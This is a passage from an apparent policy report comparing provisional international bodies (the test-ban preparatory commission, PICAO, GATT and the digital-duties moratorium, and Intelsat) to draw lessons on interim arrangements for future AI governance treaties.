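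Johnson (1996) reported in *First Preparatory Commission Meeting of the CTBTO* that the commission's first session broke off on 22 November without agreement on a budget, structure or personnel.

The conference cannot meet until the treaty enters into force, and for that 44 named states must all ratify. These are states that had nuclear technology when the treaty was negotiated. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that are missing:

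- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed it.
- Russia signed and ratified it but revoked its ratification in 2023, which put it in the same position as the United States.

Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons, counting Israel, which does not confirm having them. Britain and France are the only nuclear powers that have ratified. Support elsewhere is close to universal. Gungor (2026), in *UN chief says nuclear tests 'shatter trust,' wants global test ban*, reports 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Tonga ratified as recently as the summer of 2026.

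The founders clearly did not expect the commission to last for decades, though they did not say how long it would last. In their resolution, they referred to the "rapid and effective establishment" of the permanent organisation and told the commission to prepare that organisation's first-year budget. Article XIV of the treaty provides for a conference on speeding up ratification if the treaty is not in force three years after it opened for signature. The conference can encourage the missing states to ratify, but it cannot bring the treaty into force without them. If three years is a fair guide to what the founders expected, the commission has lasted about ten times as long.

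### What the commission can and cannot do

The commission's main work is building and running a worldwide network of sensors to detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material drifting from an explosion. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. The founding resolution allows the commission to build this network and a centre that analyses the data, and to run both "provisionally as necessary".

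All signatories fund the preparatory commission, whether or not they have ratified the treaty, on a scale adapted from the United Nations' own budget scale. A state that is more than 365 days late in paying loses its vote until it pays, unless the other members accept that the delay was beyond its control. The commission tries to decide by consensus but can settle matters of substance by a two-thirds vote, so one reluctant member cannot block its budget. These rules give it a much firmer basis than the word "preparatory" suggests. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, told reporters that its monitoring network can detect even a relatively small nuclear explosion anywhere in the world (AP, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*, 2026).

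The commission has no power to inspect, because the treaty allows inspectors to visit the site of a suspected test only after entry into force. Until then, the commission may write an inspection manual, train inspectors, and buy and test equipment. The manual remains a draft until the first conference approves it. The treaty's Executive Council does not exist yet, because the commission can only prepare for its election.

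Since 2019 the US State Department has publicly expressed concern about Russian and Chinese activities related to nuclear testing. In late 2025 President Trump accused both countries of carrying out tests, which they deny, and announced that he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. If the alleged explosions were too small for the monitoring network's sensors to register, its data cannot show whether they happened. An inspection might, although traces of a very small test could be hard to find, and the accused state would have to be a party to the treaty.

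At the end of August 2026, UN officials still described renewed nuclear testing as a danger to prevent. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned that any test could lead other states to conduct their own.

So far, states have mostly observed the ban. The world saw more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and has seen fewer than a dozen since. North Korea carried out six of them, and India and Pakistan carried out the others. No signatory has openly tested. IPPNW, a campaign group of doctors, considers all signatories compliant, but the American accusations contradict this. The commission is responsible for only part of the restraint. Russia and China describe their own policies as moratoriums, which a government can end by announcement. But the commission's sensors make it harder to test in secret, and their provisional status makes little difference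 to that.

### Entry into force

The two cases differ most clearly in their rules for bringing the permanent treaty into force. The Chicago convention needed any 26 states, half the number at the conference. The test-ban treaty has 179 ratifications, so if it needed only half its signatories, or 94, the commission would have closed long ago.

If the Chicago convention had required Soviet ratification by name, it would still not have been in force in March 1953, almost five years after PICAO's final date. The Soviet Union did not join PICAO, and it is absent from the list of the convention's members that the UK Foreign Office published that month. Some states that had signed the convention, including Costa Rica, Ecuador, Honduras and Uruguay, had not ratified it by then either.

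A treaty that needs ratification by every state on a list can fail to enter into force even when each of them is very likely to ratify. If governments decided independently and each of the 52 nations at Chicago had a 60% chance of ratifying, at least 26 would do so about 95% of the time. Under the same assumption, all 44 states listed in the test-ban treaty would ratify only 41% of the time, even if each had a 98% chance of doing so.

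In practice, states' decisions to ratify are linked. Floyd has called for the United States, Russia and China to ratify together, since each has reason to wait for the others. This would supply three of the nine missing ratifications and might make some of the others easier to obtain. India, for example, would find it easier to give up testing if China had done so. The links can also lead a state to withdraw its ratification, as Russia did in 2023, which raised the number missing to nine.

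The high threshold was deliberate. A common standard for airport radio is useful to the states that adopt it even if the Soviet Union does not. A test ban is worth much less to a nuclear power if its rivals can keep testing. With a threshold of 94, Britain and France might have found themselves bound while the United States, Russia and China were not, and might have refused to ratify on those terms. The 44-state rule protected them from this. But it also let any one of the 44 keep the treaty out of force, and India had already rejected the text when the General Assembly adopted it.

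With a lower threshold, the 179 states would have a permanent organisation and could inspect one another, and the missing states would face a working treaty instead of a proposed one. But the sites that cause the most concern would remain closed to inspectors.

Under a successor clause, the length of the interim period therefore depends on another treaty's entry-into-force rule. An AI inspectorate's founding agreement could end with the same sentence as PICAO's, yet the inspectorate could last for decades if the later AI treaty required both the United States and China to ratify. If negotiators have not yet written that treaty, the inspectorate's founders cannot know whether they have agreed to a short interim period or a long one.

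### The three-year cap

There is little evidence that PICAO was short-lived because of its three-year limit. The convention entered into force well before the limit, so governments never had to decide whether to let PICAO lapse. When the New Zealand Delegation explained to its parliament how long PICAO would last, it mentioned the 26 ratifications and the possibility of other arrangements, but not the limit. One delegation's summary is weak evidence, but the omission would be strange if the limit had been driving the talks. Governments visibly responded to two other dates, the deadline for Council seats in 1945 and the common deposit date in 1947.

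The cap may have had some indirect influence. It meant from the start that governments could not treat PICAO as a permanent substitute for ICAO, and officials planning for 1947 would have known that the alternative was new negotiations by mid-1948.

A similar cap probably would not have helped the test ban. It would have ended the commission in November 1999 unless the signatories extended it. Without an extension, the states that most wanted the monitoring network would have lost it, although most of them were willing to ratify. A state content to stay outside the treaty would have had no reason to change its mind. The signatories would most likely have extended the commission, perhaps several times. A long-stop date puts useful pressure on governments only if those holding up the successor would also miss the interim body.

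### Demand for the service

Governments wanted an aviation organisation quickly because airlines needed common rules for radio, maps and air traffic as services resumed after the war. That need does not explain why they replaced the provisional organisation, PICAO, which was already producing standards that many members were applying. Delegates at Montreal even decided they did not need special steps to make the standards legally binding, since members had already promised to apply them.

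There is also demand for nuclear test monitoring, which the commission provides. Demand for a service helps a body survive, whether it is provisional or permanent. A provisional body that does its job well can reduce the pressure to replace it, much as the trade secretariat that began as a preparatory commission kept working for decades.

It matters more which powers the provisional body lacks. PICAO lacked the convention's procedure for adopting standards by a two-thirds vote of the Council, a procedure its members were happy to accept. The test-ban commission lacks on-site inspection, the power its supporters most want and one that a state with secrets at its test sites might prefer to avoid. Such a state could be better off under the provisional arrangement than the permanent one, because it can use the sensor data without admitting inspectors.

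### Great-power interest

The United States wanted a permanent aviation organisation and ratified the convention in August 1946, the twelfth state to do so. It has not ratified the test-ban treaty in thirty years, and neither has China. This difference in interest matters, but it would have mattered less under a different rule for entry into force, as the Soviet case shows. PICAO kept the twenty-first seat on its Council open in case the Soviet Union joined. At Montreal, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and most of the European members wanted to keep waiting, while the United States, Canada and the South American republics did not. The meeting voted by 20 to 18 to fill the seat and gave it to Ireland. The members could stop waiting for a great power because the convention could enter into force without it.

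The test-ban treaty's signatories have no such option. The treaty cannot enter into force until all nine ratify, so one great power's reluctance is enough to prolong the commission. The two explanations work together, and two cases are too few to separate them properly.

The two bodies also differed in how they treated governments that had not ratified. When PICAO ended, a government outside the convention lost its vote and its eligibility for a seat on the Council. The Montreal resolution therefore instructed the Interim Council to choose a date for ICAO's first Assembly that would allow the widest representation of states on the new Council.

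The test-ban commission, by contrast, admits every state that has signed. The United States and China have the same vote as a state that ratified in the 1990s, and Russia's membership did not depend on the ratification it revoked. Ratifying would give these governments new obligations but no new influence until all 44 had ratified. The commission could have given them more reason to ratify by reserving votes for states that had done so, but it would then have risked losing contributions from some of the world's largest economies, and perhaps access to monitoring stations on their territory.

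## Provisional trade rules: the General Agreement of 1947 and the moratorium on digital duties

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) stayed provisional for longer than the test-ban commission has. Governments began applying it on 1 January 1948, before it had formally entered into force. They apparently expected a permanent trade organisation to take over most of its rules within about two years, but they were still applying it provisionally in 1995.

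Unlike GATT, the temporary moratorium on digital duties lasted because governments kept renewing it. In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which had replaced GATT, agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as downloads. The moratorium expired in March 2026, when members could not agree on how long to extend it.

### A quick start

In 1947 twenty-three governments negotiated tariff cuts in Geneva while also drafting a charter for an International Trade Organization (ITO). A conference in Havana completed the charter in March 1948. The *Havana Charter for an International Trade Organization* covered employment, economic development, business practices and commodity trade as well as tariffs. The narrower General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) recorded the tariff cuts, and its Part II copied trade rules from the draft charter so that a government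 could not offset a tariff cut with an import quota or a discriminatory tax.

Several delegations warned that formal acceptance of GATT could take a long time, according to the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*. The negotiators wanted to show results sooner, so eight governments, including the United States, Britain, France and Canada, agreed to a Protocol of Provisional Application. From January 1948 they would apply the tariff cuts in full, but Part II only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Other governments could join on the same terms, and any government could leave on sixty days' notice.

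The exemption for existing laws made the quick start possible, because no government had to ask its legislature to change a law first. The United States joined by executive agreement, without a vote in Congress. The drafters thought it pointless to demand new legislation for rules that the charter would soon replace, and worried that changing laws early might prejudge the talks in Havana.

The WTO's *Article XXIX The Relation of this Agreement to the Havana Charter* reprints the final version of GATT's handover clause, which the parties drafted in September 1948. The clause was to suspend Part II from the day the charter entered into force. The rest of GATT would continue alongside the ITO as a framework for the tariff cuts, so the founders never meant the whole agreement to be temporary. If the charter was not in force by 30 September 1949, the parties had to meet before the end of that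 year to decide whether to amend, supplement or maintain GATT.

The article combined a successor clause with a review clause. It had no long-stop date, so GATT would continue if the parties failed to meet or could not agree.

The Havana conference also created an Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization (ITO) to prepare the ITO's first conference, including a draft budget, staff rules and a study of possible headquarters. Like the test-ban commission, it had no end date.

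### Why the charter failed

President Truman sent the charter to Congress in 1949, but neither chamber voted on it. Protectionists objected to an international body with a say in American trade policy. Some business groups that favoured freer trade also opposed it, because they thought it allowed too much use of import quotas and state planning and gave American investors abroad too little protection. The charter's breadth helped this coalition form, since each chapter gave someone a reason to oppose the whole. On 6 December 1950 the State Department announced that it would not submit the charter to Congress again.

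GATT probably made the charter's failure easier to accept. American exporters already had the Geneva tariff cuts, so Congress could ignore the charter without losing the cuts. If the cuts had depended on the charter, its supporters would have had a stronger case, though a hostile Congress might have given up both.

Legally, the charter could take effect without the United States. If it was not in force by the September 1949 date, the Secretary-General of the United Nations was to ask the governments that had accepted it whether they wanted to bring it into force among themselves. But by the end of 1950 no government had deposited an acceptance with the United Nations, according to a 1953 secretariat note quoted in the WTO's *Institutions and Procedure*. Liberia had accepted the charter, Australia had accepted it on condition that Britain and the United States did too, and Sweden's parliament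 had authorised its government to join, but none of the three had completed that step.

The test-ban treaty names the United States as a state that must ratify before it can enter into force. The Havana Charter did not, but other governments waited for the United States anyway, because a trade organisation without the largest trading nation was of little use to them. A low threshold for entry into force therefore shortens the interim period only if the treaty is useful without the states that stay out. This was true of common aviation standards but much less true of trade rules, and it would probably not be true of limits on AI development.

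### A deadline without consequences

The parties did not hold the meeting that Article XXIX required them to hold in 1949. In March 1950 they postponed it to a date they would choose later. In October 1953 they called a general review of GATT for October 1954 and declared that it would count as the overdue meeting. The review opened almost five years late, and GATT's rules applied throughout the delay.

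Forethought's 2045 deadline for permanent arrangements on AGI has the same weakness. GATT's members did not even need to break their promise openly, because they could decide among themselves to postpone the meeting.

During the review of 1954–55, GATT's members tried several ways to make it permanent. They drafted an agreement for a new Organization for Trade Cooperation to administer GATT, but too few governments accepted the agreement. They also tried to make it easier for governments to accept GATT definitively. Under the rule reproduced in the WTO's *Article XXVI Acceptance, Entry into Force and Registration*, GATT would enter into force definitively once governments with 85% of the members' trade had accepted it. The United States had 20.6% of that trade and Britain 20.3%, so either could prevent this by not accepting.

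Existing laws were the obvious obstacle to accepting GATT definitively, so the members agreed unanimously that a government could do so and still keep its exemption for those laws. Even so, the only governments that ever accepted definitively were Haiti, which accounted for 0.1% of the trade, and Liberia, which later withdrew.

The terms help explain why. A government that accepted definitively with the exemption had to list its main non-conforming laws, and the members would hold a yearly review of its progress in changing them. Under provisional application, it did not have to report those laws. Definitive acceptance brought new obligations and hardly any new benefits, since GATT's members already benefited from one another's tariff cuts.

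The members also tried to delete Article XXIX, which referred to the Havana Charter, though by then nobody expected the charter to enter into force. All but one accepted the deletion, but the amendment needed unanimity, so they eventually abandoned it and the article stayed technically in force. In 1984 Canada was still citing the charter to defend its rules on foreign investment. The panel hearing the dispute was not persuaded, partly because Article XXIX assumed that acceptance of the charter was still pending, and it no longer was.

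### How GATT acquired an organisation

Almost forty years after GATT began, SUNS (1986), a trade news service, pointed out that "the general agreement does not even mention the Secretariat or the Director-General." The text provided only for the parties to meet from time to time. In September 1948 they asked the interim commission to lend them its staff. The commission had finished most of its own work by 1949, and from January 1951 its staff worked only for GATT's members, who paid the entire cost.

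The commission met once. Its executive committee met four times after 1950, three times to install a new head and once to dissolve the commission. *The International Trade Organization and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, a United Nations yearbook chapter for 1960, still listed the ITO with the note "Not yet established".

GATT's membership and institutions meanwhile grew. In 1960, a council took over business between the annual sessions, and committees on trade and development, tariffs and other subjects followed. GATT had 84 members by 1978, up from the original 23, according to the United Nations' *The Interim Commission for the International Trade Organization*.

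The members adapted the legal arrangements as needs arose. In 1957 the interim commission, which legally employed the staff, made an agreement with the United Nations that let them join its pension fund. When Peter Sutherland became Director-General of GATT in 1993, the commission's executive committee met to appoint him Executive Secretary of the commission as well. Its chairman explained that one person had to hold both posts so that the secretariat could sign contracts and take part in the pension fund. He added that in practice people had virtually ignored the distinction for over forty years.

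GATT persisted by taking on more functions. Each met a practical need, and governments could add it without deciding that GATT should be permanent. But each also made GATT harder to end, because a government that wanted to close it would have had to find another place for the tariff cuts, the dispute procedure and the staff. Only four members ever gave notice to withdraw from provisional application, although withdrawal took just sixty days.

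The September 1949 date suggests that the founders expected to wait about 21 months for the charter. Provisional application lasted 48 years, about 27 times as long. The agreement also remained in active use, as governments continued to negotiate tariff cuts and litigate disputes under it.

### What provisional status cost

The clearest drawback was the exemption for old laws. In 1949 Brazil had taxes that discriminated against imports. The members concluded that the taxes violated GATT's rules but that Brazil could keep them for as long as it applied GATT provisionally, because a 1945 law required them. When Uruguay complained about trade barriers in fifteen countries in the early 1960s, six used the exemption to defend some of their barriers, including American quotas on wheat and wheat flour.

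Nobody knows how much trade the exemption prevented. When the members asked one another in 1955 for lists of protected laws, thirteen governments replied, and about half of them had such laws. Members had no legal duty to answer, and those that listed laws did not treat their lists as complete.

The exemption probably did less harm over time, because the members interpreted it narrowly. From 1949 it covered only laws that left the executive no choice. Governments could amend an old law without losing the exemption only if the change did not make the law less consistent with GATT.

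A later dispute concerned an American copyright law of 1891 that restricted imports of books printed abroad. In 1976 Congress added a sunset clause under which the restriction would expire on 1 July 1982, but in 1982 it postponed that date. A GATT panel ruled in 1984 that the European Communities had been justified in treating the expiry date as a real change of policy. It decided that a government could use the exemption for existing laws to keep an old restriction but not to restore one that it had started to remove, so the exemption did not cover the postponement.

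Governments kept invoking the exemption almost to the end. In 1992 the United States used it to defend state laws on the distribution of alcoholic drinks. The panel rejected the defence. The United States let the members adopt the panel's report but formally recorded its disagreement with that finding.

A less visible loss was everything in the charter that GATT did not contain. Article XXIX committed governments to observe the charter's general principles on employment, development, business practices and commodities as far as their executive powers allowed. These promises had little effect without the organisation that would have overseen them. GATT's supporters could argue, probably rightly, that the charter failed because of its breadth and that the choice in the late 1940s was between narrow rules and none. But once the narrow agreement worked, governments that cared mainly about tariffs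 had little reason to reopen the other subjects, and many of the countries that wanted rules on development had less bargaining power.

### Why GATT gave way in 1995

A round of trade negotiations from 1986 to 1994 created the WTO. Governments wanted rules on services and intellectual property, which did not fit in an agreement on trade in goods, and they wanted one organisation to administer all the rules. The WTO agreement entered into force on 1 January 1995. It took over most of GATT's text but left out the Protocol of Provisional Application and the general exemption for existing laws.

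The organisation governments designed in 1955 would mainly have administered rules they already had. The WTO came with new access to foreign markets, and governments could not get the whole package by staying in GATT. This comparison fits the rest of GATT's history, in which governments had little reason to make the existing rules permanent until a permanent agreement offered them something more. It doesn't prove that the larger package made the difference, because other things had also changed in forty years.

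GATT had no end date until December 1994, when its members decided to terminate the instruments of provisional application one year after the WTO agreement entered into force. They allowed themselves to postpone this by at most another year. They wanted a fixed date so that governments could plan. This deadline was much safer than one set in 1948 would have been, because the members already knew when the successor would start and could give the slower ones a year to join.

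The transition also put pressure on governments that delayed, because during the overlap WTO members could withhold the new concessions from GATT members that had not yet joined. The test-ban commission has no comparable way to reward ratification.

The interim commission also ended in 1995. Its staff carried out the WTO secretariat's duties until the WTO appointed its own staff, and the transfer agreement dissolved the commission on the day of those appointments. The WTO agreement provided for GATT's secretariat to become the WTO's as far as practicable. As with PICAO, the provisional aviation body, most of the people involved could expect to keep working after the handover.

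### The moratorium on digital duties

In May 1998 ministers meeting in Geneva declared that WTO members would continue their practice of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026), a Reuters explainer, describes the moratorium as originally temporary and lists software, e-books, streamed films and video games as examples of what it covered. Members renewed it roughly every two years, usually at the WTO's ministerial conferences.

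The WTO makes such decisions by consensus, so any one of its 166 members can block a renewal, and that risk recurs at every conference. Even if each renewal had a 90% chance of success, the chance of ten in a row would be only about 35%.

The moratorium still lasted almost 28 years, perhaps partly because members renewed it as part of a bargain. They also had a moratorium on intellectual property complaints against policies that break no rule. Developing countries relied on this second moratorium to protect public health measures, according to Financial Express' *E commerce moratorium to come up at WTO’s Geneva meeting*. A government could, for instance, overrule a drug patent without fear of such a complaint. India wanted to keep this protection but disliked the moratorium on digital duties, while the United States wanted the digital moratorium most, so each had something to offer the other.

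The main argument for ending the digital moratorium was lost revenue. A paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, estimated that developing countries had forgone up to $10 billion in duties in 2017. For India the loss could exceed $500 million a year, according to ETV Bharat's *WTO MC* (2026). These estimates depend on how much digital content the moratorium covers and on whether governments would tax it. A study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that value added tax on imported digital services could largely replace the revenue.

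The OECD's point is a stronger reply to the argument about revenue than to the one about industrial policy. A value added tax normally falls on domestic and foreign suppliers alike, whereas a customs duty also shelters domestic firms. Sofia Scasserra of the Transnational Institute, a think tank, argued that the moratorium had entrenched the dominance of large technology companies and done little for digital industries in poorer countries. Anyone who wants to build up those industries will not regard a value added tax as a substitute for a duty. Supporters of the moratorium saw shelter from foreign competition as the danger. The United States, the European Union, Canada and Japan wanted to make the ban permanent because it made digital trade predictable, and more than 200 business organisations called for an extension.

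The growth of digital trade also increased opposition. As people replaced discs and printed books with downloads and streaming, the moratorium, which had cost governments little in 1998, covered more and more commerce. Each renewal therefore cost governments more and was worth more to the companies that benefited.

In 2024 ministers extended the moratorium but decided that it would expire at their next conference or on 31 March 2026, whichever came first. The explicit expiry removed an ambiguity that had helped the moratorium survive before. The Seattle conference of 1999 had collapsed without renewing it, but ministers meeting in Doha in 2001 agreed to maintain the practice.

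### The failure in Yaoundé

Members brought four proposals to the next conference, which opened in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026. The United States and a group that included Switzerland each proposed making the moratorium permanent. The African, Caribbean and Pacific countries and Brazil each proposed extending it until the conference after Yaoundé, and Brazil also wanted a committee on digital trade.

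By the last day, members disagreed mainly about how long the extension should be. The United States pressed for about five years, and Brazil insisted on a shorter one. According to the American government's account, USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members agreed to extend the moratorium to 31 December 2030, and Brazil and Turkey blocked it. If this is accurate, even India was willing to accept an extension of almost five years.

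The press release comes from one side of the dispute. Participants from Africa, South America and Asia who spoke to Third World Network, a group critical of the WTO, blamed American tactics, saying the United States had made too much of the conference depend on a permanent ban. IISD, a Canadian research institute, reports that formal adoption of a plan for reforming the WTO also depended on a deal on digital duties. This link should have discouraged a veto, but Brazil and Turkey did not give way, and the conference adopted neither the plan nor a deal.

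The two accounts agree on enough to show how the moratorium ended. Brazil had proposed a shorter extension, so the main opponents, Brazil and the United States, both preferred some extension to none. The American negotiators may have thought that another two-year renewal would only give their opponents a new chance to demand concessions in 2028. Brazil may have thought that a longer extension would deny it that chance until the end of 2030. Each could hope that the deadline would force the other to yield, but neither did in time.

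According to the WTO's closing report, which the Shanghai university SUFE reprinted in its newsletter as *MC14 concludes with adopted decisions, progress on key outstanding issues*, Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala noted that the moratoriums on digital duties and on intellectual property complaints would both expire at the end of the month. She asked members to finish a package in Geneva that included a draft decision on electronic commerce. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) gives the expiry date as 30 March, the day the conference ended, but the one-day difference has had no practical importance.

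Members have not revived the moratorium since. The WTO's General Council, which acts between conferences, took no decision on it at its 5–6 October 2026 meeting, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

The moratorium's expiry allows governments to charge duties but does not require them to. The moratorium could therefore persist in practice if most governments decide that duties are too hard to collect or would provoke retaliation. IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026) predicts that efforts to preserve the ban will continue in other forums. The United States has proposed a separate agreement among willing members.

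A separate agreement on electronic commerce, backed by 67 WTO members, has its own ban on digital duties. Its backers wanted to make it part of WTO law, but that also requires consensus, and other members blocked it. According to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, several backers announced on 28 March, during the Yaoundé conference, that they would try to bring the agreement into force through interim arrangements while still seeking its incorporation.

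These interim arrangements are in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Singapore and China defended them in July. In October the United States argued that the Director-General had no authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who receives ratifications, because the WTO had not recognised the agreement. The European Union disagreed, as Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports. If the arrangements go ahead, they will depend, as GATT once did, on a permanent legal status that a few governments can withhold indefinitely.

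### What a single veto can do

Changing GATT's text and renewing the moratorium both required unanimity, so a small minority could keep the text in force or end the moratorium. In the 1950s one government blocked the deletion of a GATT article about a charter that had already failed. The moratorium ended in 2026 because two governments opposed extending it, although by the American count 164 others wanted to.

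If ministers had written in 1998 that the moratorium would last until members adopted permanent rules on electronic commerce, it would probably still be in force, because Brazil's refusal to accept a deal in Yaoundé would have prolonged it. Conversely, if GATT had needed unanimous renewal every two years from 1948, its members would have faced more than twenty votes before the WTO existed, and any member could have demanded concessions at each one.

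GATT might have survived some of those votes, because its members had far more to lose. Each had received tariff cuts from the others, and they shared a secretariat and a procedure for settling disputes. The moratorium had none of these. Companies relied on it, and their lobbying probably helped win several renewals, but in Yaoundé that was not enough to overcome a dispute over a few years.

Finke's five-year limit on computing power is closer to the moratorium than to GATT, since it lapses unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension. It would also restrain an industry whose value may grow quickly during the five years, so renewal could look more expensive at the end than at the start. Finke avoids one problem that arose in Yaoundé by setting the length of the extension in advance, at two years. The parties could still refuse to extend the limit, but they would be less likely to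 lose it because they disagreed about the extension's length.

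## Intelsat: an interim agreement replaced by a permanent one

In 1964 the founders of Intelsat, an organisation that owned a global network of communications satellites, promised to hold talks on the future of their interim agreement. They opened the talks on schedule, and a permanent agreement replaced the interim one in February 1973, about three years later than planned. GATT's members were supposed to hold a similar meeting by the end of 1949 but did not do so until 1954.

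Intelsat's handover was harder than the one in civil aviation, where no government lost much when the provisional body became ICAO. The United States lost its majority of Intelsat's votes and its power to block decisions on its own. The American company that managed the satellites also lost that job after a transition.

### The bargain of 1964

In 1961 the United States committed to building a global satellite system, and in 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company, to set up the system with other countries. American engineers were far ahead. According to Forethought, European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

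The United States wanted a quick success in the space race, which the Soviet Union was winning. It also wanted to act before new transatlantic cables reduced the demand for satellites, and before AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from America, built its own network for rich countries. The resulting agreement, reprinted in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), needed only two governments to enter into force, so it took effect on 20 August 1964, the day it opened for signature.

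Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which the negotiators based on forecasts of telephone traffic. This method favored the United States, partly because it also counted long domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii. The annex gave the United States 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Members that joined later could receive at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6% (83% of 61%). Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1% and the minimum as 50.5%, but the first figure is probably an error, because 83% of 60.1% is slightly less than half.

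The partners still had some influence. Intelsat's governing committee could take ordinary decisions by majority vote, but fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the choice of satellites, needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5 points, so the United States needed some European support. For the first two phases of the system, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points on the most urgent matters if the committee had not decided within sixty days. The Europeans could therefore delay the first satellites but not stop them. COMSAT managed the system under the committee's direction.

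In return, the partners got a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, which would put Europe in a stronger position later. Forethought reports that the American negotiators expected to make promises about the definitive arrangements in exchange for early control, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

### How the talks started on time

Article IX of the interim agreement required the committee to report on the options within a year of the global system becoming operational, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The report had to cover "all shades of opinion" and consider both creating a new permanent organisation and keeping the interim arrangements permanently. The United States then had three months to convene a conference. The parties would "seek to ensure" that definitive arrangements were established as early as practicable, "with a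 view to their entry into force by 1st January 1970".

The article also fixed four principles for the outcome. The definitive arrangements had to:

- follow the aims in the interim agreement's preamble, which included a single global system;
- be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates the use of radio frequencies;
- safeguard the members' investments;
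- give all parties a chance to contribute to general policy.

These principles limited how much anyone could lose. The United States had invested most, so it gained most from the third, while small members could use the fourth to argue for an assembly. But the principles did not settle how many votes each member would have or who would manage the satellites, which turned out to be two of the hardest questions.

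Article XV kept the interim agreement in effect until the definitive arrangements entered into force and set no deadline for that, so the agreement would continue if the talks failed. The United States could have convened the conference, rejected every proposal and kept its majority. The other members' remedy was to leave on three months' notice, after paying what they owed and a share of the future cost of existing contracts.

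Even so, the United States tabled an outline of definitive arrangements in October 1967, fifteen months before the committee's report was due. The outline appears in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, a collection of mostly American papers. The committee delivered its report in December 1968. The fixed date helped because Intelsat did not reach every continent until 1969, and the committee could have waited until 1970 if the deadline had depended only on the system becoming operational.

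The report graded the support for each view, from a bare proposal to unanimity, so delegates arrived knowing which points they had already settled. American officials used these grades to annotate a full draft treaty dated 21 February 1969. The conference opened in Washington three days later, within the three months allowed.

### Why they finished late

Progress then slowed. The first conference had too many alternatives to choose from, so it set up a committee to reduce them, and the committee met three times in 1969. At a second conference in February and March 1970, Japan and Australia proposed a compromise, which a working group spent the rest of the year turning into a treaty. The final conference opened in April 1971 and agreed on the text in May. It could change the unresolved parts by a two-thirds majority, so no single government could hold up the text.

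In an interview for the COMSAT History Project, Abbott Washburn, who negotiated for the United States, gave one reason for the delay. He recalled that the members, some 69 by then, wanted an international organisation instead of an American-dominated one. The key issue was how far the United States would agree to this.

The conference adopted the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), which opened for signature on 20 August 1971. It entered into force on 12 February 1973 (the date in the Maltese government's copy), three years and six weeks after the target. Delegates agreed on the text about 16 months late, and signature and ratification took another 21 months.

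The interim agreement thus lasted eight and a half years, 1.6 times the planned length of about five years and four months. This overrun was far smaller than GATT's or the test-ban commission's. Intelsat's target was also unrealistic, because governments would have had only nine months to negotiate and ratify a treaty if the committee and the United States had each used all the time they were allowed.

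Where a duty specified who had to act and by when, that party acted on time. All the parties shared responsibility for meeting the target date for entry into force, and they missed it. GATT's members also shared the duty to hold their overdue meeting, and they agreed to postpone it. The United States could not have postponed the Intelsat conference as easily, because it alone had to convene the conference and every other member would have known who was responsible for a delay.

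### Eight days to spare

The permanent agreement could enter into force once two-thirds of the interim members had accepted it, as long as they held at least two-thirds of the shares. The United States held more than half the shares, so it could block the agreement. No other government could do so alone, whereas each of the 44 states named in the test-ban treaty can keep that treaty from entering into force.

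The negotiators also set a deadline for ratification. The agreement had to enter into force within eighteen months of opening for signature, by 20 February 1973, or not at all. Because it took effect sixty days after reaching the ratification threshold, governments had until about 22 December 1972 to reach it. They did so around 14 December, about eight days before the deadline.

Unlike a long-stop date, this deadline put pressure on the governments that wanted change, because missing it would have kept the permanent agreement from entering into force and left the interim one in place. If the United States had wanted to keep its majority, it could have delayed its acceptance until the deadline passed, leaving the other members to negotiate an extension or start again.

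Governments that had not ratified could not keep the old terms, because the new agreement ended the interim one for everybody. A state that had signed but not yet ratified could ask to apply the new agreement provisionally, but only for two years, whereas GATT's members could apply theirs provisionally with no time limit.

### What the United States gave up

The American papers of 1967 and 1969 make it possible to compare what the United States wanted with what it accepted.

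| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Opening American position | Permanent agreement, 1971 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes one member could cast | 61% at first, and never below about 50.6% for the United States | 50% | 40% |
| Could the United States block a major decision alone? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manager | COMSAT, with no end date | COMSAT, replaceable only if both the board and the assembly agreed | COMSAT until February 1979, then Intelsat's own Director General |
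| Separate regional systems for international traffic | Not allowed | Not allowed | Allowed after consultation |

The loss of the veto probably mattered more than the fall from 50% to 40%. The American proposal would have required two-thirds of the votes for major decisions, so a member with 50% could have blocked any of them, including a decision to replace COMSAT. The final text kept the two-thirds rule but also let a proposal pass if all but three members of the board supported it, however few votes those supporters held. The United States and two allies could therefore lose even with well over a third of the votes.

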